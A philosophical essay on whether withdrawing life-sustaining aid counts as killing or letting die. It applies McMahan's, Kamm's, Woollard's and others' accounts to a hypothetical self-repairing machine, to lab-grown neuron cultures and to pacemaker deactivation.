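In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan looked for the empirical criteria people use to decide whether someone who removes life-saving aid kills or lets die. He settled on whether the remover also provided the aid, whether the aid needs more from its provider or now sustains itself, and whether it is already working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the remover merely lets the victim die if and only if he provided the aid himself and it either still needs something from him or has not yet started to work; otherwise, he kills the victim.

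McMahan's best-known example is Burning Building. A person jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net below and leaves. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy did not provide the net, so he kills the jumper. In a second version, the firefighter himself moves the net to catch people at another building. The net needs nothing more from him, but nobody has landed in it yet. He is withdrawing his own aid before it has started to work, so McMahan thinks he lets the jumper die.

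In Impoverished Village, a man has given his accountant full power over his money. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote village, and the man phones to stop him. The villagers die because of his call, but he hardly seems to have killed them. In Samuel Rickless's case Hospital, the aid is already working. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it, and she disconnects the first patient to save them. By McMahan's questions, she lets the first patient die, because she provided the respirator and keeping him on it would continue to use the hospital's resources.

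McMahan also allows one person to act on another's behalf. A second firefighter may move the first one's net, and if the keeper sends an electrician to disconnect the machine, the electrician's act counts as the keeper's own.

The same questions apply to six ways a machine might lose power. In the first, the keeper's prepaid electricity runs out and he does not buy more. In the second, he pulls out the plug, and in the third, a stranger does. In the fourth, the machine is running its repairs on a charged battery the keeper gave it, and he takes the battery back. In the fifth, the machine has a larger solar panel than the example machine's, strong enough to power self-repair, and a passer-by removes it. In the sixth, the keeper has already stopped supplying power, neighbours are on their way with a generator, and he bolts the door.

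| Act | Did the same person provide the aid? | Does it need more from its provider? | Is it already working? | McMahan's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper does not renew the supply | Yes | Yes | The next instalment is not | Letting die |
| Keeper unplugs the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Letting die |
| Stranger unplugs it | No | Yes | Yes | Killing |
| Keeper takes back the battery | Yes | No, if it was a gift | Yes | Killing |
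| Passer-by takes the machine's own panel | No | No | Yes | Killing |
| Keeper locks out the neighbours | No | Yes | No | Killing |

The first act involves no removal, and hardly anyone would call it killing. Warren Quinn described a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace, but one day rushes off to save some friends instead. He lets the neighbour die, although the neighbour was in no danger beforehand. *The Total Artificial Heart and the Dilemma of Deactivation* (Bronner, 2016) quotes Frances Kamm making a similar point about food. Most people have never faced the threat of starvation because someone has always supplied their food. If the supplier stops, they face it for the first time, but the supplier still only lets them die. So a keeper who stops supplying power does not kill the machine merely because it was in perfect order until then.

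The second and third acts involve the same hand movement and the same loss of current. McMahan distinguishes them only by who was providing the aid. This seems right if the keeper needs the electricity for something important, since a stranger with an equally good use for it would still be interfering in someone else's arrangement.

The battery is a harder case. If the keeper only lent it, the machine was still using something of his, so taking it back counts as letting die. If he gave it away but the machine has not yet connected it, taking it back also counts as letting die, because the aid is not yet working. It is hard to believe that connecting a gift makes so much difference. The condition about aid that has not started to work is more plausible for a firefighter who still controls his net than for someone who has given away a battery.

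Locking out the neighbours raises a different problem because the keeper owns the door, so he could claim that he had only stopped providing access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty with a man who stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, it may count as aid that he is still supplying, and opening it would merely let the man die, which nobody would accept. McMahan needs some way to stop people from describing every obstacle they own as aid they have withdrawn.

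### One label for every removal

Quinn and Bennett, by contrast, call all five acts after the first doings. For Quinn, a person does harm when his most direct contribution to it is an action, and unplugging, taking and bolting are actions. Bennett counts unplugging as a doing because only a few of the ways the keeper could have moved would have pulled out the plug. The medical ethicists Miller, Truog and Brock likewise hold that withdrawing life support kills, because it is an act that makes the difference between life and death.

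The Impoverished Village case is a problem for this view because the man who telephones also acts. Quinn saw that withdrawals of this kind might need "special amendments" to his account. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard's survey of attempts to define the distinction, says he never explained them.

Rickless, by contrast, treats all five as allowing harm. The wear was already under way, and each act only removes or keeps out something that would have held it off. He thinks the enemy in Burning Building looks like a killer because he is malicious. If a passer-by moved the net to save five other people, Rickless would say that the passer-by merely let the jumper die. The gallows are different because the condemned man faced no threat until someone opened the trapdoor, which started a new harmful sequence. The example machine is always wearing out, so this exception doesn't apply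 to it. By Rickless's account, a passer-by who takes its solar panel lets it die.

Woollard tests the point about malice with two cases that have the same good motive. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. He may take a net of his own that he had put out for a stranger. But if the net belongs to the stranger, taking it seems to be killing, and wrong. In a machine version, the keeper could power Violet's ventilator from the mains supply he pays for or from the machine's own panel. His motive would be the same either way, so it cannot explain why taking the panel seems worse.

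Jonathan Schaffer's observation about guns raises a further problem for Rickless. In many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Rickless could answer, as he does about the gallows, that the victim was under no threat before. But then the distinction between killing and letting die depends almost entirely on what counts as an existing threat, and very little on whether someone removed a barrier.

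The remaining option is to put unplugging in a third category, which Matthew Hanser calls preventing people from being saved and which also fits the bolted door. He thinks preventing a rescue is morally equivalent to letting die, other things being equal, but worse if the agent does not own the resources the victim needs. The keeper therefore needs about the same justification for unplugging his own supply as for declining to renew it, while the stranger and the passer-by need a stronger one. Hanser and McMahan classify the act differently but recommend much the same conduct in practice.

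Timothy Hall thinks that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, and that the rules about such denials do not come from the personal rights people have before there is any political society. If he is right, a law that entitled machines to electricity could change whether unplugging one wronged it. Such a law would not affect whether crushing the machine was wrong.

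Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling harm. Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* that they ask whether something the agent did is relevant to the harm, and whether a complete causal process connects the two. A man who pushes a cart into someone meets both conditions, and a man who fails to stop a rolling cart meets neither. The keeper who unplugs his machine meets only the first, because the process that ruins the machine begins with its wear. Barry and Øverland think that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. The keeper would then have to give up more than Webb to spare a machine, but less than Cole.

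Their two conditions do not mention ownership, so they put the keeper and the passer-by in the same category. Woollard objects with a case in which a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Victor's own car stands in its path. Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. She thinks Bob does harm, because a person's property normally stays where it is while he is using it, so removing the car is part of what kills Victor. The machine's panel is like Victor's car. Parts that belong to a victim's body raise the same issue more sharply.

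### An experiment with a rolling cart

These philosophers rely mostly on their own reactions to the cases, but Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), asked other people for theirs. They ran three experiments, each with 240 American users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and nobody could take part twice. Each participant read one of eight short stories, so 30 people read each story in each experiment.

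In Push, John pushes a cart that rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In Stayback, the cart is already rolling and John fails to put a rock in its way. In Remove, he takes away a rock that would have stopped it, much as a stranger might pull out the machine's plug. In Interpose, he puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, much as the keeper bolts the door. Each story has one version in which John knows what will happen and could easily avoid it, and another in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

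In the first experiment, participants classified John's conduct as either doing harm or allowing harm. In the second, participants could also choose enabling harm. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | Chose "allowing" from two labels | Chose "enabling" from three labels | Average agreement that John should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
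| Push, John knows | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, John does not know | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Remove, John knows | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, John does not know | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Interpose, John knows | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, John does not know | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Stayback, John knows | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, John does not know | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

With only two labels, people placed Remove between the clear cases. Controlling for what John knew, the odds that someone would call Remove allowing harm were about 3.7 times the odds for Push and about a ninth of the odds for Stayback. With three labels, people most often chose "enabling" for both versions of Remove and Interpose. Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should use three categories instead of two.

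The evidence for a third category is weaker than this suggests. Of the 30 people who read about a knowing John in Remove, 11 chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing, which looks more like disagreement than a shared concept. More than half of those who read about an unknowing John in Push also chose enabling, even though he pushed the cart himself. Some participants may have used "enabling" as a milder word for harm that was not John's fault. According to Woollard, Barry and Øverland later argued that judgements about clear cases such as Push do not shift with the agent's knowledge or intentions. But in their own first experiment, the share who called Push allowing harm rose from 17 percent when John knew to 43 percent when he did not.

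The answers about compensation showed a clearer pattern. People treated John much the same whether he knowingly removed the rock or knowingly pushed the cart, but if he removed the rock unknowingly, they treated him much like an unknowing bystander. They might be similarly lenient toward someone who unplugs a machine by mistake while vacuuming. But nothing in the stories indicates who put the rock there or who owned it, so they are more relevant to a stranger who unplugs the machine than to a keeper who cuts off the power he supplies.

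### Whose electricity it is

If blame affects how ordinary people classify these cases, it might affect philosophers too. McMahan was aware of this risk. He thinks that a mother who starves her baby strictly lets it die, and that many people say she kills it only because her conduct is as wrong as killing. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu agree with him about the mother, but in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* they accuse him of the reverse mistake, calling some killings letting die because they are permissible.

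Persson and Savulescu's suspicion comes from the question of whether aid needs more from its provider. McMahan says that it can, even when the provider doesn't have to do anything more, such as press a button, so long as the aid uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". Persson and Savulescu reply that resources properly belong to someone if he may rightfully use them. McMahan would then be classifying the unplugging as letting die because the keeper has a right to take back his electricity. It would be circular to argue from this that the keeper may unplug the machine because he only lets it die.

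Persson and Savulescu propose a test without moral terms. Roughly, a person lets something happen if it will happen unless someone changes the situation, he knows he could make the change, and he decides not to. A keeper who lets the prepaid supply run out meets this test. One who pulls the plug does not, because he makes a change himself, regardless of whose electricity it is. Persson and Savulescu would say that he causes the wear to kill the machine, rather than that he kills it, since they reserve "kill" for producing the cause of death, which here is wear.

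Persson and Savulescu apply the test to Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised the removal of his feeding tube and treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu object that removing the tube changed something and so caused his death. If the staff had instead waited for the bag of liquid food to run out and not hung another, they would have let him die.

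This contrast seems too slight to matter much morally, and Persson and Savulescu think it doesn't matter at all. They find it absurd to forbid people to withdraw aid they were free never to give. A keeper who worried about the difference could install a meter that cuts the power each month unless he presses a button. He would never need to unplug the machine again, but it would be no better off and he would be no less responsible for it.

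They also challenge McMahan with an example about fish. He accepts that someone who empties his own aquarium lets the fish die, since he was supplying the water. On this view, if a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, the owner would kill that fish but let the others die. Likewise, a keeper who switches off a row of sockets might let nine machines die but kill the tenth, because a neighbour had been paying for the tenth machine's electricity.

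McMahan could answer the charge of circularity by saying that owning something does not always make it permissible to take it away. Woollard imagines a man who removes his own net from under a falling stranger because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder. McMahan can call it letting die and still condemn it, so he cannot be using "letting die" just to mean withdrawals he approves of. We can also find out who pays for a machine's electricity before deciding whether that person may cut it off. The keeper owns the electricity whether he unplugs the machine out of curiosity or because he needs the power for a hospital.

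McMahan's account would still depend on who is entitled to what, so it would not be morally neutral in the way that he and his critics both wanted. Woollard is content with this, provided that the entitlements do not rest on need. That condition matters a great deal for the machine, because if needing mains power entitled the machine to it, the keeper would be taking something that belonged to the machine, and unplugging it would be like driving away Victor's car. If long dependence could create such an entitlement, as long occupation sometimes protects a tenant, the same act might be letting die in the first month and killing in the tenth year.

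Persson and Savulescu also object to saying that a keeper who unplugs the charger "lets" the machine die. If he leaves it plugged in, he lets the machine live, so he would be letting something happen whatever he did. They think that letting makes sense only when the alternative is to cause a change. Ordinary speech is looser. We say that a woman holding a climber's rope lets him fall if she opens her hand, even though her alternative is to keep her grip.

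McMahan could say that the hospital had been feeding Bland continuously, and that removing the tube and withholding the next bag were two ways to stop. Bronner describes other defenders of this view, who accept that turning off a ventilator is an act but say that by doing it the doctor stops saving the patient. Similarly, a swimmer who starts to haul a drowning man ashore and then gives up lets him drown. This seems a better description of what the keeper does too. But the moral question then depends on whether he was free to stop, and we can't answer that by calling the act letting die.

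### When unplugging only suspends the machine

Unplugging the charger would have a different effect if the example machine had no solar panel to power its thinking. Suppose its memory also keeps its contents without power, as many of the analog devices described earlier do. The machine stops thinking at once but keeps what it has learned for now. Its hardware still wears out, losing 0.8 points a day with servicing. If someone reconnects the machine on day 10, it restarts at 92 points with its knowledge intact, but if nobody reconnects it by day 50, it is permanently lost.

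This kind of suspension is closer to a general anaesthetic than to death, because the machine can still wake up. But it can do so only on its own hardware, and only until that hardware decays too far to run it.

If nobody ever reconnects the machine, it has its last thought on day 0 and loses as much conscious life as if the keeper had crushed it. With the solar panel it would have had another 50 days of thinking, though it might have spent them aware that it was failing. Suspending the machine differs from crushing it because for 50 days the keeper could change his mind or someone else could step in. If he leaves the door open for the neighbours, the machine has a chance that Cole's machine never had, but that chance nearly disappears if he bolts the door and means never to go back.

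All this assumes that losing power does no damage in itself. Persson and Savulescu describe a patient whose body has adapted so thoroughly to a life-prolonging drug that he will die of shock, not of his disease, if the supply stops. They think that withdrawing the drug would clearly be killing, because it produces a new cause of death. Bronner agrees, and adds that it would still be killing if the patient asked for it. If a sudden loss of voltage scrambled the machine's weights, unplugging it would be killing for the same reason, even if the keeper owned all the electricity. Kamm accepts that stopping the drug kills, but thinks that it has practically the same moral weight as letting someone die by ending aid. On that view, a keeper would hardly improve his moral position by turning the voltage down slowly instead.

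A keeper might also unplug the machine for a week, intending to reconnect it, and then lose interest. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, in which someone can still prevent their own past act from killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. Nathan Hanna argues that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. Her duty is therefore stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue. But it is weaker than the duty not to kill, because she may not drive over an unconscious man even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea.

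Suppose that on day 49 the keeper has time either to reconnect his suspended machine or to save five others. He should reconnect his own machine first if unplugging it was like poisoning the tea, but he may save the five if he only stopped giving it aid. On McMahan's account, the keeper only stopped giving aid, so he may save the five, but a stranger who had pulled out the same plug should reconnect the machine first.

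Short suspensions also add up. Once power returns, repair only keeps pace with wear and never restores lost points, so the example machine won't restart once it has spent 50 days unplugged in total, whether all at once or a weekend at a time. One keeper might leave it off for 49 days in all and sell it at 60.8 points without mentioning this. If the buyer then unplugs it for a day to move furniture, it will never start again, though most of the damage happened while the seller had it.

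## Living neurons whose keepers supply everything

If its keeper did nothing more for it, the example machine would last 40 days, while human neurons growing on a chip would last a few hours. Two companies, FinalSpark in Switzerland and Cortical Labs in Australia, let outside researchers use computers that contain such neurons. These computers are the nearest existing things to a mortal computer. The neurons repair themselves as other living cells do, but they cannot find food, keep warm or get rid of their waste.

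As Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, FinalSpark grows organoids, balls of brain tissue about half a millimetre wide, from a commercial line of human stem cells. After twelve weeks, technicians place each organoid on eight electrodes that stimulate the neurons and record their firing. A pump pushes liquid food through a tiny chamber under the tissue, replacing the chamber's contents about every eleven minutes. Every day or two, a second pump replaces some of the old liquid with fresh liquid from a refrigerator. The organoids sit in an incubator, where sensors track the temperature, humidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide.

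Cortical Labs' CL1 has a flat layer of about 800,000 human neurons on an array of 64 electrodes, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). It needs no incubator because it contains its own pumps, temperature control, gas mixer and waste filter. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, described it to The Independent as "like a body in a box". An undated company poster, Doherty, Azadi and colleagues' *Design and Creation of a Perfusion Circuit for Advanced Long-term Neuromodulation*, gives an idea of what this life support involves. The poster's circuit kept the liquid oxygenated, near body temperature and at a steady acidity, and filtered out the lactic acid and ammonium chloride that the cells produce.

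How long the neurons live depends heavily on this equipment. Doherty and colleagues' main difficulty was keeping neurons alive outside an incubator for more than three or four hours, and their system kept them alive for 28 days. Cortical Labs now claims that the CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six months. FinalSpark's first organoids survived on the electrodes for only a few hours, and its best ones now last 100 days. Organoids that it keeps on a shaker, away from the electrodes, can live for years.

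When a culture dies, what it has learned is lost. Nobody can adjust its connections one by one, and Jordan and colleagues describe the relation between its inputs and outputs as unknown and changing, so nobody can copy its learning into another culture. The loss may be small. In one of their experiments, a series of electrical pulses left some trace in an organoid, though one far short of knowledge. The pulses shifted the average position of the organoid's activity, and a simple classifier could tell recordings made before the pulses from those made afterwards with 95.5 percent accuracy.

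FinalSpark has replaced the organoids on its electrodes more than 250 times, at least four at a time, so it has used over 1,000. Jordan and colleagues do not describe what happens to the old ones, but they report putting some mature organoids into glutaraldehyde, a preservative that kills cells, to examine them under an electron microscope. Cortical Labs advertises the CL1's six-month lifespan but does not explain how a customer should end a culture.

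### Whether a culture could have moral status

Researchers who ask whether anyone could wrong a neuron culture are mostly thinking of future cultures. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, that the experiments are still "so far away" from anything relevant to ethicists. An ethicist still attends all his laboratory's meetings so that they can discuss problems such as consciousness before they arise. Spichak lists moral status among the concerns about more advanced models. The editorial *Intersection between the biological and digital* summarises a review by Hartung and colleagues, which says that brain organoids raise questions about consciousness and moral status.

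Some of the field's vocabulary makes the matter sound more urgent than the experiments show it to be. Cortical Labs lists a paper whose title claims that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience" when they play a simulated game, but neurons could change their firing in response to feedback without feeling anything. Jordan and colleagues released dopamine to "reward" an organoid for firing more in response to a stimulus. A chemical that rewards a whole animal need not be pleasant for half a millimetre of tissue, and Jordan and colleagues caution that their single experiment cannot show that the rewards caused the increase in firing.

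The CL1 has roughly one neuron for every 100,000 in a human brain. These experiments give little reason to think that it feels anything, though its small size doesn't prove that it feels nothing. On Woollard's view, being alive would not by itself give it a claim to its own body. FinalSpark's researchers say that they didn't need ethical approval for studies on humans because they used established commercial cell lines, but that reason concerns the donors and leaves the status of the organoids open. The moral comparison therefore needs an imaginary culture that is much more advanced than these and can feel, but is just as dependent on its pump.

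### Stopping the pump or poisoning the dish

Suppose a keeper wants the electrodes for a new culture. He could switch off the pump, and the neurons would use up the oxygen and sugar around them and die within hours. Or he could send poison through the same tube and kill them in minutes. McMahan asks who provides the aid and whether it needs more from that person. By those tests, the keeper lets the culture die if he stops the pump but kills it if he uses poison.

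Persson and Savulescu would agree that only the poison kills, but they would say that stopping the pump also causes the death.

Frances Kamm gives a third way to distinguish killing from letting die in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* (1994). In her view, an agent who supplies the original cause of death, for example by stabbing the victim, kills. An agent who removes a defence against some other cause kills if the victim had that defence independently of the agent, and lets the victim die if the victim depended on the agent for it.

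On this account, a keeper who stops the pump lets the culture die even if something unexpected, such as mould, kills the neurons before hunger does. Kamm describes a hospital that connects a patient to a machine because of kidney failure. Another employee later disconnects the patient on the hospital's orders, and the patient dies of a new infection. The hospital still only lets the patient die, because its machine had been protecting the patient from that danger too.

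It matters who removes the defence at FinalSpark, because its software lets researchers in other countries control the pumps over the internet. On Kamm's account, a remote researcher who stopped a pump out of spite would kill the culture, since it had never depended on him for food. If FinalSpark asked him to stop the pump, he would be acting for the provider, like the second hospital employee, and would let the culture die.

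### Fish from a tank and fish from the sea

A breeder's fish depend on him much as a neuron culture depends on its keeper. McMahan holds that taking fish out of the sea kills them, but that a breeder who empties his own tank only lets his fish die. Persson and Savulescu find it peculiar that where the fish came from could matter, as in their example of the stray sea fish in the tank.

A defender of McMahan could answer that the stray fish now depends on the breeder too. If it can't get back to the sea, only his water keeps it alive, and he lets it die with the rest. If he could easily return it to the sea, leaving it on the table deprives it of a life it could have without him, but the same is true of any bred fish that could survive there. The test is whether the fish could now survive without the breeder, and its origin is relevant only as evidence of that.

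The same reasoning applies to neurons. Suppose someone cuts a piece of brain from a healthy animal and keeps it alive in a dish. He removes it from a blood supply he never provided, which looks like taking a fish from the sea. But once in the dish, the tissue depends on his pump as much as a culture he grew from stem cells would. If he then stops the pump, he lets the tissue die, though he may also be responsible for having cut it out.

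Persson and Savulescu also think that taking a creature away from its life support differs from ceasing to supply it. They test this with a person's own death, where moral disapproval should not affect how people classify the case. A man in a blizzard keeps his shelter warm by feeding a fire. If he stays inside and stops adding wood, he lets himself die. If he walks out into the snow, as Captain Oates did on Robert Scott's South Pole expedition, he causes his own death, even though he had been providing the warmth himself. Similarly, a keeper who let the liquid food run out would let the culture die, but one who carried the dish out of the incubator would cause its death.

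McMahan, in *On Harming and Killing* (2005), rejects the comparison. He thinks it unreasonable to describe a person in a shelter, even his own, as continuously providing life support for himself, so the man who walks out is not withdrawing aid. This argument is more convincing about the shelter's walls than about the fire, since someone who has to add wood all night does seem to be keeping himself alive. Either way, the culture differs from Oates because someone else supplies what it needs.

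How weak something is depends on what you compare it with, which is a problem for the suggestion that the cold killed Oates while neurons outside an incubator die of their own weakness. Persson and Savulescu make this point in answer to a similar suggestion about foetuses. Oates was no more vulnerable to cold than other men, but he was far more vulnerable than a penguin. Neurons in a dish are fragile compared with a healthy person, but the neurons in that person's head would also die soon without blood.

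### Killing someone who depends on the killer

Kamm's point that someone who is let die loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time matters for the poison as well as the pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as the first of two features that can make letting die easier to justify than killing. The second is that the alternative is for someone to impose on the agent, for example by requiring his effort or resources. Kamm thinks a killing with both features is morally equivalent to letting die.

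The features matter because of what Kamm calls the Entitlement Thesis. It holds that a person is entitled, relative to someone else, to what she has independently of them, even if she needs help from others to keep it. The duty not to take this away is stricter than the duty to give her more. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator therefore has a strong claim against a stranger who might unplug it, and a weaker one against whoever supplies it.

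Poisoning the dish seems to have both features, apart from the few hours the neurons would have survived without the pump. Kamm accepts a similar conclusion about people. If someone injects lethal poison into a person he is keeping alive, and she loses only life that his aid would have given her, Kamm calls this a clear case of killing but says it may be permissible.

Disturbingly, this implies that the more a being depends on its keeper, the less difference there is between the keeper destroying it and ceasing to help it, because it has less that is independent of him. If neuron cultures had moral status, a company that bred more fragile ones would be freer to poison them, unless making them fragile gave it a duty to look after them.

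Kamm's view does not always permit people to destroy what depends on them. She says someone with a duty to save a life can wrongly let a person die by starting to help and then stopping. If the keeper owed it to the culture to keep the pump running, he would not be free to stop it, and so would not be free to use the poison either.

Dependence is also relative to a particular person. A newborn baby needs constant care, but usually more than one person could provide it. A father who smothers his baby while a neighbour is at the door ready to take it deprives it of a life it could have had without him. Suppose another laboratory offers to adopt the unwanted culture, but its van won't arrive until tomorrow, and the neurons will die before then unless the keeper runs the pump overnight. Their years at the other laboratory therefore depend on his help too, and by Kamm's first feature, poisoning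 them tonight takes from them only the few hours they could live without the pump. It is hard to believe that their claim to those years depends so much on how soon the van arrives.

FinalSpark's use of glutaraldehyde raises a different difficulty. A keeper who poisons a culture to free his pump wants to stop supporting it, but one who preserves it for a microscope wants to use its tissue, and might support it for another month to get a better specimen. If the culture were a person, killing it for its tissue would seem much worse than disconnecting it, although it would lose the same life either way. Kamm's example was of killing someone to end aid, and she could judge killing for another purpose differently. But then her two features would not fully explain when killing a dependent is as easy to justify as letting it die.

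Woollard's account gives another reason to distinguish poisoning the culture from stopping its pump. If the neurons belonged to the culture as a body belongs to a person, the poison would damage something of the culture's, whereas stopping the pump would only withhold something of the keeper's. This would be true however little time the culture had left. Kamm measures how much life the victim had independently of the agent, so for her a totally dependent being's claim against poison is hardly stronger than its claim to continued support, but on Woollard's account its body could still belong to it.

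### Dividing the example machine's remaining life

The example machine could live for some time without its keeper, so Kamm's first feature distinguishes crushing it from cutting off its support more clearly. If a keeper who has been supplying both mains power and servicing crushes it on day 0, only the loss of the first 40 days makes this worse than ending his help, as in Cole's case. The machine would have needed mains power for the next 160 days, and servicing as well after day 200.

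Kamm discusses the same pattern with a person. If a helper stops giving aid and the person would live for a while without it, killing her during that time takes life that the helper was not providing. Kamm says that the helper then has the same relationship to her as any intruder. By this reasoning, a keeper who had already stopped all aid could not justify crushing the machine on day 39 by saying that he used to support it, and would have to wait another day for it to fail.

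Kamm's first feature concerns the help that the victim needs from the agent at the time, so the keeper's past help does not count, even though the machine would not have its 40 days without it. Over a year of full support, wear takes 365 points from the machine, self-repair restores 292 and servicing restores the other 73, which is why the keeper might claim that its whole reserve came from him.

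McMahan makes a related point about money. Suppose a poor man steals a wallet containing a million dollars. If the owner tackles him at once and takes it back, the owner merely lets him be poor. If the thief lives as a rich man for a couple of years before the owner recovers everything, the owner makes him poor, even though the money was never rightfully his. A poor guest who lives in someone's mansion and drives his limousine never becomes rich independently of his host. McMahan attributes the difference to how stably each man possesses the wealth.

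McMahan applies this to a man who steals a kidney and lives with it for a long time. He now says that taking it back would kill the thief, though most people would think it permissible. He credits Persson and Savulescu with correcting his earlier view that the owner would merely let the thief die. The machine possesses the repairs it has already made as stably as the thief possesses the kidney, and it did not steal them. Its access to tomorrow's electricity is more like the guest's use of the limousine.

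How much of the machine's future counts as independent also varies with who destroys it. If one person supplied its power and another serviced it, each could say that the machine depended on him, but the number of days each would take from it by destroying it would differ.

| Who crushes the machine on day 0 | Help it would still have had from others | How long it would have lasted without that person |
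|---|---|---|
| Keeper who supplies both | None | 40 days |
| Person who supplies only mains power | Servicing | 50 days |
| Person who supplies only servicing | Mains power | 200 days |
| Stranger who supplies neither | Both | No fixed end |

The electricity supplier could thus take away much more of the machine's future just by withdrawing aid than the servicing supplier could. By Kamm's test, if either supplier crushed the machine, the servicing supplier would need to justify taking 200 days from it, and the electricity supplier 50.

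One might also credit the machine with at least some of the 160 days between day 40 and day 200 that the keeper claims to have provided. The machine uses the keeper's electricity to restore 0.8 points a day, and without its repair mechanism it would fail on day 40 however much power the keeper supplied.

But the calculation can't divide credit for the 160 days between the electricity and the repair mechanism, because the machine would lose all of them if it lacked either one. Kamm's test depends only on what the machine would have had without the keeper, which is still 40 days. Similarly, a person's body digests food and renews its own tissues, but someone who stops feeding her still withdraws aid. Neurons in a dish also repair themselves, using sugar that the pump supplies.

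The machine's work would make a difference if it could save some of what it received. Suppose it had used mains power to charge a battery that could run its repairs for 30 days. Without further help, it would lose only 6 points in those 30 days and then last another 34 days, for a total of 64. A keeper who crushed it would deprive it of 64 days that it could have had without any more help from him.

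The machine might also earn its electricity by doing paid calculations. Kamm still counts help that someone owes under a contract as aid, and suggests that failing to provide it may be less bad than interfering with what a person has independently. By her account, a keeper who broke such a contract and cut off the power would wrong the machine but would still only let it die. If the machine had already stored the electricity it earned, draining the battery would be more like taking back the kidney. To avoid this, a keeper could supply power only as the machine used it, and the machine would never have more than 40 days of its own.

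## Turning off a pacemaker

A pacemaker sits inside the body it keeps going, unlike the neurons' pump and the example machine's plug, which are external. Doctors have argued for more than two decades about whether switching off an implanted heart device kills the patient or lets her die. Much of the argument is about whether the device has become part of her.

According to *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only*, it is still widely accepted internationally that doctors may sometimes withdraw life-sustaining treatment but may never practise active euthanasia. Anyone who holds this view has to decide whether turning off a pacemaker is more like withdrawing treatment or more like active euthanasia, and the answer affects whether a doctor may do it.

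### What the devices do

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. The effect of switching it off depends on why the patient needed it, and *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* describes two common reasons. In the first, the heart's natural pacemaker, the sinus node, works badly. This does not threaten the patient's life, but without the device her fainting, breathlessness or fatigue may return. In the second, electrical signals fail to pass from the heart's upper chambers to its lower ones, and pacing protects her from sudden death.

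Doctors call patients pacemaker-dependent if they have no heartbeat of their own when the pulses stop. Portig, Karaaslan and colleagues (2023), in *Patients’ Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*, warn that switching off the device may kill such a patient immediately. A slow backup rhythm may instead take over, leaving her alive but dizzy and short of breath.

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart only when it falls into a dangerous rhythm. Switching the device off has no immediate effect, and the patient may die of something else before she would have needed it. Dying patients have good reason to want it off, because it can shock them repeatedly in their last hours.

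A left ventricular assist device is a pump that moves blood from the heart's left lower chamber into the aorta, the main artery. The pump sits in the chest, but its controller and power supply are outside the body, and someone must change or recharge the batteries every 8 to 12 hours (Roggi and Picozzi, 2020, *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?*). A patient whose own heart can no longer pump enough blood dies between 20 minutes and 48 hours after the device stops.

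### When a treatment becomes part of the patient

In *Within You / Without You*, the physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy (2007) defines killing as an action that creates a new, fatal disorder in someone's body, with no therapeutic purpose and with the intention of causing death. A person allows someone to die if he removes or withholds a treatment for a fatal disease she already has, whether or not he intends her death. These definitions do not cover a nurse who kills a patient by injecting the wrong drug, but Sulmasy is mainly concerned with deliberate medical decisions.

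Transplanted hearts are a problem for these definitions. A transplant treats a fatal disease that the patient already had, so a doctor who stopped the new heart with an injection of potassium chloride could claim he was only withdrawing a treatment. Sulmasy thinks this would be no different from stopping the heart the patient was born with. He therefore needs a way to tell when something that began as a treatment has become part of the patient.

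An implant isn't part of the patient just because it is inside the body. Sulmasy compares a hormone implant under the skin of a man with prostate cancer to a skin graft on a woman who has survived a severe burn. A doctor should take out the implant if the man asks, but most surgeons would refuse to remove the graft, because the woman would die of infection. Only the graft seems to be part of the patient, even though the implant is further inside the body.

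Sulmasy also doesn't think it matters how long the treatment has lasted. He describes a man who has used a ventilator for 30 years after polio, is not depressed and decides he has had enough. If anything, doctors might respect his request to stop more readily than if he had made it after a week. It also makes no difference that a defibrillator works only intermittently, since patients may stop kidney dialysis, which is intermittent too.

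Sulmasy begins his own proposal by separating regulative treatments from constitutive ones. A regulative treatment moves the body back towards its normal state, as a drug for fever does. He classes the defibrillator as regulative because it corrects the heart's rhythm without supplying one, and he holds that regulative treatments never become part of the patient. A constitutive treatment, such as a pacemaker, a ventilator or insulin, takes over a job the body can no longer do.

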